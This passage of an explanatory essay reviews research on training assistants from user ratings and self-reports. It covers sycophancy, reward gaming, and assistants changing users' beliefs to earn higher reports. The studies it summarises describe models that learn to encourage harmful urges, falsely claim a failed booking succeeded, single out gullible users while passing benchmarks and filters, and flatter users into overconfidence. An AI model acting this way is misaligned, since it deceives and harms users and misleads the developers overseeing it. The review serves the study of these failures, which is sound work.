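The researchers tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, and on HelpSteer2. They added it to three methods that train a model directly on pairs of replies, using two starting models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Scores on Arena-Hard, an automatic test with difficult requests, rose in 10 of 12 cases. In a typical case, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3's win rate against a reference model rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the comparisons that raters had marked as least confident achieved about half of that gain, raising the win rate to 45.2%. Weighting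 without the reliability estimates lowered it from 43.7% to 42.5%.

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from deciding which answers to discard. On MultiPref, the method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for simple averaging. It is hard to know whether the extra ties are cases where nobody had a preference or where people disagreed, but the method leaves the pair out of training either way.

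Reliability here means agreement with a shared answer, so a person with unusual but consistent tastes scores as less reliable. If a rater disagrees with the others on almost every pair, the procedure learns to treat her vote for A as evidence for B. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a related method that gives less weight to raters whose choices conflict with the preferences the model is learning, which risks discounting people's choices because they disagree with the model. The two methods also produce very different reliability estimates for the same raters. On MultiPref, *RE-PO* places most of them close to full reliability, with a tail of less reliable ones, while Huang and colleagues find an average of 0.65 and attribute the lowest scores mainly to raters who had judged very few pairs. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the team used each rating's position in the list in place of a rater's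 identity.

Comparing people with one another can't show whose self-reports are unreliable. If our user rates her mood at 45 and everybody else reports 70, their answers are no evidence that hers is wrong. A developer would have to estimate her reliability from her own repeated answers, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for raters, and multiply her contribution to the training loss by that estimate. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, with enough other questions in between that people don't just remember their answers. At one repeat a week, the weekly assistant would need about four months to estimate each user's reliability.

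Weighting by consistency would also change whose answers shape the assistant. Users with settled opinions would count more than users who are still making up their minds. A user who leaves the mood slider at 50 every week, whatever has happened to her, would get the highest weight.

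## How models learn to raise the report without helping the person

A user can answer consistently and still reward the wrong reply. If a compliment adds ten points to our user's mood rating every time, her ratings are very reliable, and a developer who gives consistent users more weight will reward compliments even more. A model that learns to compliment her for the higher rating is *reward gaming*, which means raising the measured reward without bringing about what the developer wanted to measure. In chatbots, reward gaming often takes the form of *sycophancy*, which is agreement or praise that the facts do not justify. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training favours the replies with the highest scores.

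### Choosing the best of ten

Suppose that every reply has a benefit v (how much good it does the user) and a flattery f (how much it raises her report without doing her any good). Across all the replies the assistant might write, v and f each follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They are also independent, so helpful replies are no more or less flattering than useless ones. Her report is

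report = v + f

The assistant drafts ten replies, and a reward model that predicts her reports perfectly picks the one with the highest score. The variances of v and f add up to 2, so the report has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen reply raises her report by an average of 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Benefit and flattery count equally towards the report, so each contributes half of the increase, or about 1.09.

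Whether she is better off depends on what flattery costs her. If each unit of flattery does c units of harm, her welfare is v − c × f, and the chosen reply changes it by 1.09 × (1 − c). The table also shows the result of choosing from a hundred replies:

| Harm per unit of flattery (c) | Change in welfare, best of 10 | Change in welfare, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.09 | +1.77 |
| 0.5 | +0.54 | +0.89 |
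| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.54 | −0.89 |

Her report rises by 2.18 with ten replies and by 3.55 with a hundred, whatever the value of c, so the developer can't tell from the reports whether the assistant is helping or harming her. If flattery does little harm, training on reports is still worthwhile, although with ten replies, choosing by benefit alone would have gained 1.54 instead of 1.09. If flattery does more harm than benefit does good, searching harder for high reports leaves her worse off.

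The even split comes from assuming that replies vary as much in benefit as in flattery. But changing a model's tone may be easier than improving its advice. If flattery has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the best of ten replies raises the report by 3.44, and four-fifths of that increase comes from flattery.

Flattery is part of the reply, unlike random error, so the model can learn to flatter more. The next round of training then starts from more flattering replies.

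### A slight preference for agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They asked for comments on arguments, poems and solutions to maths problems, sometimes adding a remark such as "I really like the argument." The assistants commented more favourably when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and less favourably when the user said they disliked it. When the researchers challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

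Those models are long out of date, but the researchers also looked for the source of the behaviour in the ratings used for training. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. The team then estimated how much weight people gave to each feature:

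P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons). Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

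No feature moved the chance of winning by more than about 6%, so agreeing with the user might raise a reply's chance from 50% to 56%. Training can enlarge this small advantage. Suppose two replies are equally likely at first and differ only in whether they agree with the user. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 56% preference means a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. If the developer penalises drift from the starting model with strength β, the policy that best balances reward against drift multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(R/β), where R is the reply's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The agreeing reply then appears 56% of the time when β is 1, as often as people preferred it, and 92% of the time when β is 0.1.

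Real training rarely reaches that ideal balance, and many other features affect the reward. As Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to select replies more strongly, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased. But the selected replies were less truthful than those the same model chose when its input included a request for the truth. People tended to prefer a correction to a well-written reply confirming a user's mistake, but not reliably.

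Later researchers have documented sycophancy in medical conversations, political questions and theorem proving. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), most of this work shows where sycophancy occurs but not what causes it, so it is often unclear whether the increase after training comes from the learned reward, the training algorithm or both. The paper proposes a framework for tracing the increase from people's comparisons to the reward and then to the policy. In the example above, both the reward and the algorithm matter, because the raters supply the bias and β determines how much training amplifies it.

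### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when users' approval is the only reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Language models also played the users, and usually a copy of Llama rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

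After each round of conversations, the researchers treated the top sixteenth by rating as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant with KTO, a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely without needing pairs to compare. The updated model held new conversations, and the cycle continued until ratings stopped rising. There were four kinds of conversation:

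- *Therapy talk:* a user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as gambling, drinking or theft. The assistant learned to encourage it.
- *Booking:* the assistant's booking tool fails, which the user cannot see. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- *Advice on an action:* a user is unsure whether to try something risky, and what they do affects how they rate the assistant later. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
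- *Political questions:* the assistant learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded such behaviour. The starting model almost always behaved acceptably outside the advice conversations, but harmful replies became common within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained assistant called her plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the stock so nobody would notice.

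The results seem to hold beyond one small model. Harmful behaviour also increased significantly in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. A simpler method, which trained the model only to imitate the best-rated conversations, gave similar results in preliminary tests, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

The researchers also asked a model trained on therapy conversations to write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though its training had never used written reasoning. The reasoning may not show how the model produced its reply, but a developer who checked it for signs of reward gaming would mostly have found expressions of concern for the user's well-being.

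### Singling out 2% of users

Many real people would object if an assistant encouraged them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. "Gameable" users rewarded the assistant for encouraging their harmful urges, while the others rewarded it for good advice. The assistant saw background notes that described gameable users as gullible or overdependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to give them harmful replies while treating everybody else well.

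Even a small group of gameable users can be enough to teach an assistant to encourage harmful urges. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and encouraging a harmful urge gains 4 rating points from each of them but loses 5 from anyone else. An assistant that cannot tell the groups apart would lose an average of 4.82 points by encouraging everyone (0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 4), so it learns not to. One that can tell them apart gains 4 points from each gameable user by encouraging only them. This raises its average rating by only 0.08 points, which a developer watching the average would hardly notice.

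The assistant learned to target gameable users even when the notes did not mention gullibility. In a follow-up where half of the users were gameable, the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to exploit the gameable users even faster than before, perhaps because describing somebody as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both groups began with identical messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart during the conversation. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

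Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Training often left scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language unchanged, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Those benchmarks do not contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who will judge its answers, so it can only learn tricks that work on the average rater. But the weekly assistant talks to the people who file the reports, and if it has access to earlier conversations, it has plenty of cues about what each person responds well to.

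### Fixes that partly backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. They did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores could have concluded that the fix had worked.

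The second approach used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The researchers tried giving it a plain instruction, giving it a written set of principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5 and remove anything above 2. They also tried keeping the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best, and using the better ones together did not always combine their advantages.

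In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. The assistant instead learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter often missed this, although it had been told that users couldn't see the booking errors. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the obvious cases, but the assistant still became harmful after training on the borderline conversations that remained.

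The best-of-ten example suggests why. A filter removes replies containing flattery it can detect, but the reward still favours whichever remaining reply gets the highest report. If the filter misses some kinds of flattery, training will increase them.

### Would real users reward the same behaviour?

These experiments can't show how often reward gaming happens in practice, because the researchers wrote the weakness into the simulated users. They acknowledge that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails and risky actions that reliably lead to better ratings. They aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and the evidence for that is good.

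The simulation may also make learning easier than in a real product, because simulated users rate every reply, while most real users rate nothing. Only the top sixteenth by rating counted as thumbs-up examples, so if gameable users gave the highest ratings, a group making up 2% of users could supply up to 32% of those examples. A copy of the model under training also played most of the users, so the assistant may have learned to exploit habits of that model that people do not share.

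Williams and colleagues reply that the findings matter if even a small minority of real users give feedback of this kind. People may like to hear that they are right, or rate a reply before its consequences appear. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. In the booking case, even a careful user can be fooled, because no user can see the failed attempt. But the traveller will find out at the airport that there is no ticket, so a later rating would penalise the lie.

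Some evidence also comes from real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human judgements can teach a model to convince raters that it is right when it is wrong. The questions concerned facts and computer code, so less was at stake than in therapy. Williams and colleagues consider the result a conservative guide to the effects of training on user feedback, because a model has less information to exploit about a rater than about a user. But raters with little time to check an answer may be easier to mislead than users who have to live with the results.

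The simulated conversations had only one or two replies from the assistant. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't significantly increase the harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about what an assistant might learn from months of weekly reports.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users contributed to a faulty update of GPT-4o. OpenAI already trained the model on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on these ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

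A reward with a fairly small weight can have this effect. Suppose that the main reward is v − 0.2f, so it slightly penalises flattery, and the thumbs reward is v + f. If the thumbs have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the total is

(1 − w)(v − 0.2f) + w(v + f) = v + (1.2w − 0.2)f

With these invented numbers, flattery lowers the total reward when w is below one-sixth and raises it when w is above that. Adding a modest new signal could therefore reverse what the model learns about flattery.

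Before the launch, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their responses with other users', and people seemed to like the update. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it probably shared the weakness of the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no launch test measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the users' approval and launched the update.

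The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

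The episode shows that favourable user feedback can accompany a change the developer soon regrets. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and reported no comparison with a version that lacked only that reward. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta's work on the heart reaction gives a cleaner comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

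| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users gave a heart to about one message in a thousand, so the 28% rise is an increase from about 1 to 1.28 hearts per thousand messages. The 9.7% rise is uncertain, with a plausible range from just under 1% to almost 19%. Safety scores also fell by similar amounts in both versions trained on hearts.

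The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often use a heart to end a conversation on a friendly note, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, and the assistant learned to write phrases such as "bye, sending love!" without asking for hearts. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the most weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

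The reward model predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier models that Meta had not trained on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts each model received. But a heart is a poor guide to whether a reply helped. The reward model couldn't reliably tell factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Meta had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be using the assistant a week later. That correlation doesn't mean that a reply written to attract a heart will make anyone come back.

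Some of the extra hearts probably reflect real enjoyment, since the trained versions were more cheerful and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The fall in helpfulness is also an estimate from another reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, and users may value different things. But neither point is a good reason for an assistant to keep saying goodbye to users who have not finished.

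Meta found no obvious goodbye loops at the lower weight, so adjusting the weights can limit the problem. Its researchers also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. A goodbye would then earn credit at the natural end of a conversation but not after every message.

### Approval for conversations that may do harm

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how users rate conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that could do more serious harm than a premature goodbye. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the assistant might distort a user's beliefs about reality, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. In the severe cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of a surveillance plot, called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word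 for word.

Another Claude model classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard because the scale had only four levels. Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, 0.076% showed severe potential for distorting reality, and severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Claude most often distorted reality by sycophantically validating what the user already believed, and much less often by inventing false information.

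The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. This held across subjects, so the reason isn't simply that people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

Ratings were also above the baseline when the conversation contained signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, but well below it when there were signs that users had made judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values. Users in the second group often expressed regret, for example by writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Someone who now believes in the surveillance plot has no such reason to complain. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage harms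 that users recognise and might encourage harms that they don't.

Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and few do. Suppose that of 1,000 users with flagged conversations, 500 are pleased and 500 are uneasy, but 4% of the pleased users and only 1% of the uneasy ones leave a rating. The developer sees 20 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 80%, although only half of the users were pleased. This would explain the high ratings of flagged conversations only if uneasy users were more likely to stay silent after them than after other conversations. That is possible, because a user with vague doubts about relationship advice has no obvious fault to report, unlike one whose code fails.

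The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, most sharply around June 2025, but the researchers could not identify the cause. Newer models might have behaved differently, users might have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different kinds of people might have started leaving ratings. As models made fewer basic mistakes, users may also have left fewer complaints about failed tasks, making personal conversations a larger share of the ratings.

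Even a complete set of ratings would not show that users prefer disempowering replies. Each thumbs-up applied to a whole conversation, and the same person might also have given a thumbs-up to a more careful answer. People who seek validation may just be easier to please.

The researchers tested whether training would encourage such replies, using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw out a disempowering reply. For each one, they generated 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the preference model to choose the best from increasingly large sets. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, the chosen replies should have been disempowering more often as the sets grew, as happens with flattery in the best-of-ten example.

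Disempowering replies became neither much more nor much less common. The preference model did not show the strong leaning toward them that the thumbs ratings would suggest. However, the grader sometimes classified replies differently for no apparent reason, which could hide a modest trend. The prompts were also artificial and deliberately difficult, so the result may not apply to ordinary use. If the preference model is neutral, training on it would not make Claude more disempowering in these situations, but it would not correct the disempowering replies Claude already gives.

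## How the model changes the people who report

Flattery can raise a user's report without improving her life. An assistant can also raise the report by changing the user. Suppose she rates her mood at 50 because the damp in her bedroom worries her. The assistant could help her get it repaired, which may take months, or convince her that a little damp doesn't matter. If it convinces her, her mood improves at once and she reports this honestly, but the damp is still there.

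A model has an *influence incentive* when it can raise its reward by changing the person who gives the report. This can arise whenever the model affects the state that the developer asks about. If that state is mood, the influence is partly intended, since the developer wants users to feel better. Trust is more problematic, because the assistant earns the same reward for introducing a user to kind neighbours as for talking her out of a justified suspicion.

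### Agreement without learning

Suppose the developer checks how well the assistant knows its user by having it predict her answer to "most people can be trusted". She answers 40. The assistant predicts 60 and talks to her as if that were her view. After each round of conversation she has moved a tenth of the remaining distance towards 60, so after n rounds the gap is

20 × 0.9ⁿ

She reaches 42 after one round, about 48 after five and 53 after ten. The assistant still predicts 60 and has learned nothing about her, but its error has fallen from 20 points to 7.

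If she had stayed at 40 and the assistant had moved its prediction a tenth of the way towards her each time, the prediction would have ended at 47 and the error would also be 7. The agreement score is the same in both cases, so the developer has to look at her actual answers to tell which of them moved. If both move a tenth of the way towards each other each time, she ends at about 49 and the prediction at about 51. Retraining on her latest answers would then fit the model to a user at 49, whose answers the earlier model had partly shaped.

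The rate of a tenth is invented, and a real user might change her answers less or refuse to change them at all. Her answers could also have changed for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

### Incentives that training can hide

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, described the problem for recommender systems. A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own incoming data *auto-induced distributional shift*. The algorithm may change people's interests or which people use the service. A news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive away moderates, and its recommender's measured performance can improve as a result.

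Even when a program could earn more reward later by changing its users, it may never learn to do so if training credits each recommendation only with its immediate result. Krueger and colleagues tested how far this protection holds with a game in which a program chooses between two moves. "Cooperating" takes half a point from the program's current turn and adds a full point to its next. A program that learns only from immediate rewards should therefore never settle on cooperating, and under ordinary training it almost never did.

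The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often spread, especially in large groups with frequent replacement. A copy that had cooperated on the previous turn had a higher score at selection, so selection favoured cooperation even though the immediate rewards discouraged it. In a separate test without selection, another short-sighted learning method kept cooperating in three of five runs because its current move tended to match its previous one.

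Developers of assistants could run into the same problem. They might train each version on single conversations, then run several versions for a month and keep the one whose users give the highest reports. That comparison would favour a version that had made its users easier to please.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Selection among 20 programs made the click predictions accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and the interests changed more overall. This extra change appeared only among programs with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that less accurate programs could not exploit their influence on readers. The researchers had built both kinds of change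 into the simulation, so it cannot show how strongly real readers respond. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier effects, largely fixed the problem in the game but did not work well in the news simulation.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

A better training procedure still needs a target, and it is unclear what the target should be when the user's preferences can change. The usual mathematical model of a program that acts over time is the *Markov decision process*. It has states of the world (s), actions (a), a rule for what follows each action, and one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person to this model. Their symbol θ stands for everything in her mind that affects how she judges events, including preferences,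 beliefs and emotions. The rule for what happens next now covers her as well as the world, and the reward depends on her θ:

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) and R_θ(s, a, s′)

For the weekly assistant, s includes the damp, a is a reply, and θ includes how much the user minds damp. A reply can change s, θ or both.

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first he hates them, so showing him one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system shows him one conspiracy theory in each of ten rounds. Scoring each round as Bob judges it at the time gives a total of −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. The original Bob would score all ten rounds at −1,000 in total, and the converted Bob would score them at +1,000.

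Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it makes the person's θ develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. For a system that adds up Bob's reactions as he gives them, converting him produces a higher total whenever there are more than two rounds.

The same arithmetic applies to subtler changes. Suppose our user would rate her weeks 60 on average if the assistant left her outlook alone and 65 after the assistant changed it, but arguing with her would lower her ratings by a total of 50 points. The gain of 5 points a week makes up for that loss after 50 / 5 = 10 weeks. The paper proves a general version for simple cases where a person has two possible outlooks and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best available without it, influencing the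 person is the best policy over a long enough period.

Optimizing only for the near term removes this incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets clicks immediately but loses readers' trust later, so it increases reward only for a system that ignores later effects.

### Eight ways to count a changing person

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. Each decides differently whose judgement counts:

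| Objective | What counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment, as the person judges it then | Changing the person pays if enough rounds remain |
| Final reward | Everything, as the person judges it at the end | Any influence pays if it leaves an approving person |
| Initial reward | Everything, as the person at the start would judge it | It can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
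| Natural shifts reward | Each moment, as the person would have judged it without the system | It cannot aim for better judgement than she would have reached alone, and influence may still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but only if the person develops as she would have anyway | It forbids helpful influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The next moment only | Influence with an instant payoff still pays, and the system can do less |
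| Privileged reward | Everything, as one "correct" version of the person would judge it | Somebody has to choose that version |
| ParetoUD | Only policies that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only such policy |

Initial reward can still lead a system to change people, even though their later judgement doesn't count towards the reward. In the paper's example, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet. His present judgement favours encouraging him, so the system does, but living as a poet would make him hate it, and he would then score every round at −10. Initial reward can also lead a system to prevent change. If it first meets Bob after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it works to keep him one, and would convert him again if he gave up those beliefs.

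ParetoUD, which the paper introduces, comes closest to ruling out harm. The letters UD stand for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

expected reward under R_θ from the policy ≥ expected reward under R_θ from inaction, for every θ the person could reach

The system picks a policy that passes and that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Tutoring might pass if the pupil would approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. Showing Bob conspiracy theories fails because the original Bob would disapprove, so the system must do nothing, even though the converted Bob would object. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

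They see the usual training on human comparisons as closest to final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. These matches between theory and practice are approximate. The counterexamples are small and made up, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a chatbot, because a user whose assistant stays silent may ask a friend, who will influence her too.

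In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran focus on how the person changes rather than on whose judgement should count. They divide preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity, and values) and argue that people form all of them partly through interaction. They conclude that developers should regulate how a system affects the way a person's preferences change over time. As they change, the preferences should stay coherent, rest on good evidence and be hard to manipulate. The changes should also leave the person more capable, and the person should endorse them on reflection.

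This allows teaching, which constrained real-time reward would rule out. But endorsement is another self-report that the model can influence, and the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Requiring good evidence might exclude his case, but then somebody has to decide what counts as good evidence.

### Surer of being right

Experiments with people show that a reply can both shift someone's judgement and win a higher rating. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

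The researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from that forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

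In the live chats, people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the others did and were 0.49 points less willing to make repairs. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.5 for repair. Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. In one imagined-dispute experiment, telling people that the reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered its ratings but did not significantly change its influence.

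A developer who trained on these ratings would reward the replies that made people surer of themselves. The amount of harm this would do is less certain. The study compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people more apologetic. Nobody had independently judged the conflicts in the live chats, so a few participants may have been right to stand firm. The study also measured intentions right after one conversation, and changes in intention tend to be larger than the changes in behaviour that follow.

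*Science*, which published the study, later printed a letter from Meng, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). Meng accepts that the experiments establish a causal link and calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding what users prefer, but raises questions about method and interpretation. The researchers concede in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor or an assistant and expect different amounts of agreement from each. This weakens the 49% figure but doesn't affect the three experiments, because they compared two randomly assigned kinds of reply.

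Cheng and colleagues also worry that repeated use will entrench such judgements. They cite Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025) as evidence that feedback between people and AI can strengthen their biases, especially as people are unaware of how much AI can influence them.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence on repeated use comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, by adding or subtracting a *steering vector*, a fixed pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model talk warmly and personally and seek a relationship with the user, while subtracting it made the model formal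 and distant. They randomly assigned one version to each of 2,028 British adults, who talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

The advantage of the relationship-seeking versions over the distant ones depended on what the researchers asked:

| Measure | Advantage of relationship-seeking versions |
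|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | 11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | 4 points |
| How helpful the model was | None detectable |
| Mood straight after a conversation | 2.5 points, fading over the month |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after a month | None detectable |

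A developer who rewarded engagement would pick a relationship-seeking model even after four weeks, though by a smaller margin. A developer who rewarded users' intention to come back would partly be rewarding an attachment that the model had created. A developer who rewarded helpfulness or health would have little reason to prefer either kind of model.

People with relationship-seeking versions missed the model more as the weeks passed but found it less engaging, while people with distant versions gradually came to like theirs more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. With every version, people came to feel less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while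 liking it less, and estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour adds one such person for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model. Random error in the ratings will have put some people in this class by chance, so the comparison between versions is more informative than the 23%.

A moderate dose of the warmth vector had the largest effects on attachment, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaves as if it had been given a little over half that moderate dose.

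People who used relationship-seeking versions also ended the month 4.9 points more inclined to think that AI is conscious, a change in worldview of the kind that the weekly assistant would measure. People who had a single conversation showed no detectable difference a month later. The study measured the repeated users at the end of their month, so it does not show whether their new belief outlasts the conversations.

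Some changes of belief do last. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), whom Cheng and colleagues cite, report in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that talking to a model can bring people out of conspiracy theories permanently, or at least for some time. Most people would welcome this change, which is the reverse of Bob's. So how long an effect lasts doesn't show whether it was good for the person.

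### Three reasons an average can rise

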